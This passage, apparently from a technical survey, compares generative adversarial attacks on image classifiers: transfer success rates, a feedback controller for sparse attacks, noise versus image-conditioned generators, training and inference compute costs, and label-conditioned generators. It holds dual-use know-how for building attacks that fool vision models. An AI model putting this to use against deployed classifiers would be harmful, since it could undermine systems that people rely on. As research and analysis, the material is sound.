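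Wang and colleagues warn against comparing categories directly, since attackers can combine methods. For instance, an attacker could also use DRA's retrained surrogate to train a generator. They add that many of the recent attacks achieve their transfer by computing extra gradients for every image.

In targeted attacks, the best generator was M3D, at 46.8%, while TTP averaged 29.9%. M3D trains its generator against two surrogates and aims to reduce their disagreement, so that the generator doesn't overfit to either. The best per-image attack designed for targeted use reached 42.2%, but L2T, a per-image attack designed for untargeted use and run for 300 steps, reached 56.6%. Generators have therefore lost the large lead they had over per-image targeted attacks in 2021.

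### Changing only a few pixels

An L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while sparse attacks limit how many pixels change. A sparse generator usually outputs a mask, which selects pixels, and the values to add to those pixels. It is trained on a fooling loss plus λ times a penalty on the size of the mask. One can't tell in advance which λ will produce a mask of a given size, such as 10% of the pixels.

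Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, adjust λ after each pass through the training data:

$$e=\frac{\rho}{\rho^*}-1,\qquad s_{\text{new}}=\kappa e+(1-c)\,s_{\text{old}}$$

Here ρ is the average share of pixels changed, ρ* is the desired share, κ sets the size of the step, and c controls how quickly earlier steps fade. Each update adds the new step s to λ, which never falls below zero. Suppose ρ* is 10%, λ is 0.020, κ is 0.01, c is 0.5 and there is no earlier step. If the generator changes 15% of pixels, the error e is 0.5 and λ rises to 0.025. If the share then falls to 5%, e is −0.5 and λ drops to 0.0225, which lets the generator change more pixels again.

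They applied the controller to three existing generators, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 10 out of 255 on each changed value:

| Generator | Five convolutional networks, before and after | Five transformers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPG | 33.0%, 42.1% | 9.1%, 13.5% |
| TSAA | 25.2%, 40.8% | 7.5%, 12.7% |
| EGS-TSSA | 29.2%, 29.5% | 8.9%, 8.5% |

GPG and TSAA improved while changing slightly fewer pixels. The gains were uneven, and both became less successful against VGG-16 and Inception-v3. EGS-TSSA already confines its mask to regions that matter to the surrogate, which seems to limit how much the controller can help.

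Without the controller, GPG and TSAA changed 10% of the pixels on average, but more than 60% of their perturbations exceeded that figure. When Song and Jung counted those as failures, the two generators' success rates across all ten targets fell to 8.0% and 6.4%, below the best per-image attack's 13.6%. With the controller, both generators again outperformed that attack.

### Transfer from a noise input

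All the generators above take a picture as input. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, worked on transfer for the noise-driven kind. They fed random noise to GAP's ResNet generator and minimised

$$-\alpha H-(1-\alpha)\log\|A_1(x+\delta)\|_2$$

where H is the cross-entropy for the correct label and A₁ is the average of the surrogate's first-layer outputs over its channels. The second term rewards a perturbation that strongly excites the first layer.

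They chose that layer because it varies least between networks. The first-layer averages of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 had a structural similarity of 0.57 (1 means identical), which fell to 0.17 in the second layer and 0.01 by the sixth. The results partly support Nakka and Salzmann's decision to avoid the early layers. With α = 0, which leaves only the first-layer term, the fooling rate on the surrogates averaged 7.0%. With α = 0.7 it averaged 91.3%, compared with 84.7% for cross-entropy alone.

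Most of that last improvement came from VGG-19, where the rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The other three classifiers gained between 0.3 and 2.3 points, so one poor training run could account for much of the difference.

Hashemi and colleagues compared how well their generator's perturbations transfer with their own runs of GAP with noise as input. When the generators were trained against ResNet-152, their loss raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 70.5% to 86.2% and on VGG-19 from 70.4% to 82.4%. When the generators were trained against VGG-16, it raised the rate on ResNet-152 from 30.3% to 36.3%. They don't report transfer for their generator without the first-layer term, and GAP's loss also has an extra logarithm, so it is unknown how much of these gains comes from the term.

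None of these studies trains both a noise-driven generator and an image-conditioned one with the same transfer loss. Weng and colleagues used the relativistic loss for both of their attacks, but neither attack used a noise-driven generator.

The nearest substitute is to set the results of different groups side by side. All of these are fooling rates on ImageNet at an L∞ limit of 10:

| Attack | Input | ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 |
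|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | None | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| GAP, run by Hashemi and colleagues | Noise | 70.5% | 30.3% |
| First-layer loss | Noise | 86.2% | 36.3% |
| GAP, run by Nakka and Salzmann | Picture | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| Relativistic loss | Picture | 96.8% | 53.6% |
| Middle-layer loss | Picture | 99.1% | 68.4% |

GAP with an image as input transferred better than the noise-driven generator, even when the latter used its special loss. This favours conditioning on an image, but the two groups trained their generators differently. Hashemi and colleagues used 10,000 training images and scaled down the whole perturbation, while Nakka and Salzmann used 1.2 million and limited each value separately. The difference in training set size probably mattered less, because the image-conditioned losses levelled off early. The iterative attack's 63.4% is another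 reason for caution, since its single, directly optimised perturbation beat four of the five generators in that column.

The near-identical patterns that Nakka and Alahi saw suggest the opposite. If a middle-layer generator adds much the same circles to every picture, a noise-driven generator trained with the same loss could learn to produce them too, and its attacks might transfer almost as well. In one set of samples from Naseer and colleagues, the classifier labelled pictures of a bee-eater (a bird), a cardoon, an impala, an anemonefish and a crane all as "jigsaw puzzle", although the attack was untargeted.

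## Architecture, loss and training cost compared

An attacker might prefer a noise-driven generator to an image-conditioned one, even if its perturbations transferred slightly less well, because a stored universal perturbation can be reused with almost no computation. The reduction in computation during training is smaller and depends mostly on choices other than the generator's input.

One way to compare the designs is to count passes through their networks. Let C be the compute needed to run the classifier forward on one picture, and let G and D be the same for the generator and the discriminator. As a rule of thumb, carrying derivatives back through a network takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and computing derivatives for its weights takes about as much again. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so it needs about 2C per training picture, while the generator needs about 3G.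 The table leaves out passes on unaltered pictures because a program can store those outputs.

| Design | Network | Work per training picture | Work per new picture | Settings in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly optimised perturbation | None | 2C | One addition | None, or a margin |
| GAP, fixed noise | Encoder and decoder | 2C, plus 3G once per batch | One addition | None |
| UAN | Decoder | 2C + 3G | One addition | Norm weight, margin, growth of the scale |
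| NAG | Decoder | 4C + 3G | One addition | Diversity weight, layer, distance |
| GAP, picture as input | Encoder and decoder | 2C + 3G | G | None |
| ATN | Encoder and decoder | 2C + 3G | G | Distance weight, reranking factor |
| AdvGAN | Encoder, decoder and discriminator | 2C + 3G + 8D | G | Two weights and a norm bound |

NAG needs twice the classifier computation because its diversity loss uses two altered versions of every picture. AdvGAN's 8D consists of 2D for updating the generator and 6D for training the discriminator on one real and one altered picture. A fixed-noise generator produces the same output for a whole batch, so it runs once per batch, which comes to 0.15G per picture with batches of 20.

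### Encoders, decoders and dense layers

An image-conditioned generator normally needs an encoder to compress the image and a decoder to produce a full-size output. A noise-driven generator needs only the decoder, because it starts from a short list of numbers. GAP's fixed-noise generator is an exception because its input is a full-size noise image.

Leaving out the encoder doesn't guarantee a small network. The UAN of Hayes and Danezis has five deconvolutional layers followed by three dense (fully connected) layers. The last of these connects 1,024 values to every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture:

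$$1{,}024\times(3\times224\times224)=1{,}024\times150{,}528\approx154\text{ million weights}$$

The other two dense layers have about 2.2 million weights between them. For CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pictures, the same last layer has only 3.1 million. At four bytes per weight, the ImageNet version of that layer takes 617 megabytes, and training it takes several times as much memory because the optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight.

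No nonlinear function follows this layer, so before scaling, every perturbation from a UAN is a weighted sum of 1,024 fixed patterns plus a constant pattern. Each pattern is the same size as a perturbation, so an attacker who wants fewer than about a thousand perturbations would use less storage by keeping them instead of the generator.

Dense layers need just as many weights in image-conditioned networks. In the Conv-FC network of Baluja and Fischer, about 137 million of the 233.7 million weights are in the last layer and 95 million are in the dense layer before it. Their much smaller Base-Deconv network ends in a deconvolutional layer that uses 4 by 4 filters to turn 128 channels into three colours, which takes 4 × 4 × 128 × 3 = 6,144 weights. *NAG* also uses a deconvolutional output, and its one dense layer comes at the start, where the input is only ten numbers.

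A layer with fewer weights can still need more computation, because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position. Base-Deconv's last layer performs about 549 million multiplications for a 299 by 299 picture, four times as many as Conv-FC's dense last layer. The dense layer's main drawback is its memory use. It also limits the network to one picture size, while a convolutional decoder can usually handle others.

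### How many pictures training takes

Each time a picture goes through a training step counts as one presentation. The papers give enough detail to work out the totals for ImageNet:

| System | Calculation | Presentations | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, either method | 5 passes over 20,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Baluja and Fischer, each target class | 6,400 steps of 20 | 128,000 | 6,400 |
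| *NAG* | 60 to 70 passes over 10,000 | 600,000 to 700,000 | 9,400 to 21,900 |
| Hayes and Danezis | 150 passes over 40,000 | 6,000,000 | 93,750 |

The two noise-driven generators trained longest, but this is weak evidence that noise slows training, because the runs stopped for different reasons. Mopuri's team monitored 1,000 held-out images and found that training levelled off after 60 to 70 passes through the training data. Hayes and Danezis list a fixed 150 passes, and training may have taken longer because they increased the perturbation's size gradually. Baluja and Fischer stopped after a tenth of one pass through ImageNet.

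The amount of computation per presentation also differs between systems. Training takes 12 million C for the UAN and 2.4 to 2.8 million C for NAG, excluding NAG's pass on clean pictures. The UAN therefore uses four to five times as much computation as NAG, although it uses about nine times as many presentations. C also varies a lot between classifiers. Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, which is much larger than the shallow VGG-F, one of the networks NAG attacked.

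Weng and colleagues provide the only matched comparison between an image-conditioned generator and a directly optimised perturbation. Training the generator still took more computation, because each update also required a forward and backward pass through it. The extra computation depends on G, and they give no training times.

### Extra loss terms and what they cost to tune

The presentation counts leave out failed and exploratory runs, which can take more computation than the final one. Baluja and Fischer searched for good values of three settings, stopping each trial after 1,600 steps, a quarter of a full run. If they had tried three values of each setting in every combination, the 27 trials would have taken as much computation as 6.75 full runs. Searching on only one target class reduced the computation needed.

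The designs need different extra terms:

- **A distance penalty**, as in the ATN and UAN, needs a weight, and a new classifier or dataset can change its best value. Poursaeed and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the output to the budget, which costs almost nothing.
- **A discriminator** adds a second network to train. Xiao and colleagues have to choose its weight along with the hinge loss's weight and bound. In Merrigan and Smeaton's face attack, the discriminator made each pass through the data a third longer.
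- **A diversity loss** adds a classifier pass and a weight, and someone has to choose where to measure the difference between two outputs. NAG's comparison of three weights required three generators. The length of the noise vector is another choice.

The diversity loss is the only loss term that follows from using noise as input, and a generator with fixed noise doesn't need it. Neither kind of generator needs a distance penalty or a discriminator. GAP uses neither, though its users still have to choose a fooling loss.

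### Attacking a new picture

Applying a stored universal perturbation takes only 150,528 additions and some clipping. FGSM requires about 2C of computation, so a trained image-conditioned generator is faster than even this one-step attack if G is less than 2C.

Poursaeed and colleagues timed their image-conditioned generators one picture at a time on two kinds of graphics processor:

| Task and generator | Titan Xp | Tesla K40 |
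|---|---|---|
| Classification, untargeted | 0.27 ms | 4.7 ms |
| Classification, targeted | 0.28 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Segmentation, U-Net | 132.8 ms | 511.7 ms |
| Segmentation, ResNet generator | 335.7 ms | 2,396.9 ms |

The Titan Xp times for classification look too low, and a few milliseconds would be more plausible. The segmentation ResNet generator took about 1,200 times as long as the targeted classification one, but the sizes of the images and networks suggest only 60 to 100 times as much arithmetic. Switching to the older K40 also slowed classification 17-fold but segmentation only four- to sevenfold. A timer that stopped before the GPU had finished could produce such figures, though the paper doesn't describe how the timer worked.

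A few milliseconds is fast enough for video at 30 frames per second, where each frame lasts 33 milliseconds. Both segmentation generators are too slow for that on this hardware. A universal perturbation would easily be fast enough, and using one in GAP's targeted attack on street scenes lowered success by only about four points.

### When training pays off

Suppose training takes time T, an iterative attack takes time a for each picture, and the trained generator takes time g. The two approaches cost the same after N pictures, where

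$$T+Ng=Na\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N=\frac{T}{a-g}$$

Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 adversarial examples takes less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and more than three hours with an optimisation-based attack. These times exclude training. If training took one hour, AdvGAN would make up that time within 334 pictures compared with the optimisation-based attack, which takes more than 10.8 seconds per picture. Compared with FGSM, AdvGAN saves only 0.05 to 0.06 milliseconds per picture, so it would need 60 to 72 million pictures to make up the hour.

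Counting passes removes the dependence on hardware. An iterative attack with K gradient steps costs 2KC per picture. Training an image-conditioned generator on M presentations costs M(2C + 3G), which gives

$$N=\frac{M(2C+3G)}{2KC-G}$$

Weng and colleagues trained with 100,000 presentations. If running the generator takes as much computation as running the classifier, the generator uses less total computation, including training, than a ten-step attack after about 26,300 pictures, and less than a 100-step attack after about 2,500. A directly optimised perturbation needs no generator, so G is zero and N = M/K, which is 10,000 pictures for ten steps and 1,000 for 100 steps. The UAN, trained with 6 million presentations, needs at least 600,000 pictures to use less computation than a ten-step attack.

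The comparison of computation depends heavily on which attack is the baseline. At its longest, Carlini and Wagner's search for a single image took twice as many gradient computations as Weng and colleagues used to train a universal perturbation.

In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained image-style generators on time series, such as records of household power use, for up to 200 passes and compared them with ten-step iterative FGSM. On one dataset, with 180 training series and 180 test series, 200 passes would take 36,000 presentations. Iterative FGSM takes ten per series, so the generator would save computation only after attacking at least 3,600 series, 20 times the size of the test set. They found that most training levelled off after 10 to 100 passes, so the savings could begin after as few as 180 series.

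The calculation also assumes that both attacks work equally well, which they didn't here. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and classifier, the one-pass generator had a fooling rate of 70.8% and iterative FGSM 79.9%. The generator had the higher rate in three of the nine. Even so, the generator's figures are the best among several architectures, and trying all of them multiplies the amount of training needed.

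Baronov and colleagues also propose a training method that needs less computation. They run iterative FGSM once on every training series, store the perturbations, and train the generator to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference. The later training passes don't use the classifier, so its size doesn't affect how much computation they need. With ten-step FGSM and 200 passes, the number of classifier gradients per series falls from 200 to ten.

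The drawback is that the generator is trained to imitate an attack and is not rewarded for fooling the classifier. Results were close to the original attack's on the largest dataset and worse on datasets with few training series. Baronov and colleagues call the original attack's fooling rate a hard upper bound, but one of their generators exceeded it on two classifiers. This is possible because the bound applies only to a perfect copy of the attack, and an imperfect one can happen to fool the classifier more often.

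### One network for many target classes

For targeted attacks, T may cover only one class. At Baluja and Fischer's rate, training a separate ATN for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 128 million presentations. Even with the small Base-Deconv architecture, these networks would have 3.4 billion weights in total. A universal attacker also has to repeat the training for each class, but can then discard the networks and keep only 1,000 perturbations.

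The alternative is to give a single generator the target label as a second input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GAP++*, did this for image-conditioned attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their network works as follows:

1. An encoder and a chain of residual blocks turn the picture into features.
2. The program writes the target as ten numbers, with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other. Ten zeros stand for an untargeted attack.
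3. It joins these numbers to the features, and the decoder turns the combination into a perturbation.
4. The program scales the perturbation to the budget, as in GAP, and the fooling loss is the cross-entropy for the target. For untargeted attacks, the target is the class that the classifier considers least likely.

The label enters only at step 3, so the features don't depend on it. To turn one handwritten 3 into each of the nine other digits, an attacker can run the encoder once and the decoder nine times.

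Training took half an hour on two Tesla P100 graphics processors. Mao and colleagues note that the time grows with the number of classes. Their loss sums over every wrong label, of which each picture has nine here and would have 999 on ImageNet. Drawing one random label for each picture would avoid the extra passes, but each class would get fewer examples.

Sharing one network apparently did not make untargeted attacks less successful. Across 24 combinations of dataset, classifier and perturbation limit, GAP++ left the classifiers 1.8 percentage points less accurate on average than GAP did. For targeted attacks on MNIST, Mao and colleagues compared GAP++ with five separate GAP networks, one per target. GAP++ had an average success rate of 12.5%, compared with 12.2% for the separate networks.

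The targeted figures are too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion. In the same table, FGSM makes the classifier choose the target about 11% of the time while causing only 6.6% errors. This can happen only if the count includes digits that already belong to the target class, which make up about a tenth of MNIST. But several of GAP's figures for the other digits are so low that the count must exclude digits already in the target class. A rate of 12% is barely better than no attack if these digits are counted, and otherwise means that both methods failed on nearly nine pictures in ten.

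A single generator may not have enough capacity to handle many classes. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Yang and colleagues therefore divided the classes into subsets and trained a label-conditioned generator for each. With 50 classes per subset, for example, ImageNet would need 20 generators.

Later systems gave the generator a richer description of the target. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, used CLIP's encoding of the class name. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* passes the name through parts of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, which return four 64 by 64 arrays, and combines these with the picture's features. It compared the three generators on eight target classes at an L∞ limit of 16 out of 255.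 The transfer columns average six classifiers not used in training:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Transfer from it | ResNet-152 | Transfer from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU, a per-image attack | 99.6% | 4.3% | 95.1% | 12.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 93.4% | 51.1% | 93.2% | 47.0% |
| Fang and colleagues | 96.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 58.4% |
| *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning* | 98.2% | 68.9% | 97.8% | 64.3% |

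The newest generator comes within 1.4 points of the per-image attack on Inception-v3 and beats it everywhere else. Some of the improvement came from masking, which takes little computation. During training, the program divides each perturbation into nine blocks and blanks out two at random, so that the other seven have to work without them. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, replacing this masking with Fang and colleagues' version lowered transfer by 9.2 points, while replacing the two-dimensional label with a CLIP encoding lowered it by 6.3. The Stable Diffusion step may also add little computation at run time, since an attacker could compute the arrays once per class and store them.

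Training still took a lot of computation. Ten passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures make about 12 million image presentations, as many as it would take to train 94 of Baluja and Fischer's single-class ATNs. The two systems have different aims, but a shared network evidently saves training only when the attacker wants to target many classes.

The table has no single-class generators, so it can't show how much sharing a network across classes lowers the success rate. Fang and colleagues provide a hint, because their shared generator outperformed earlier single-class generators after they fine-tuned it on one class. An attacker can therefore train one network for all classes and fine-tune it only for the most important targets.
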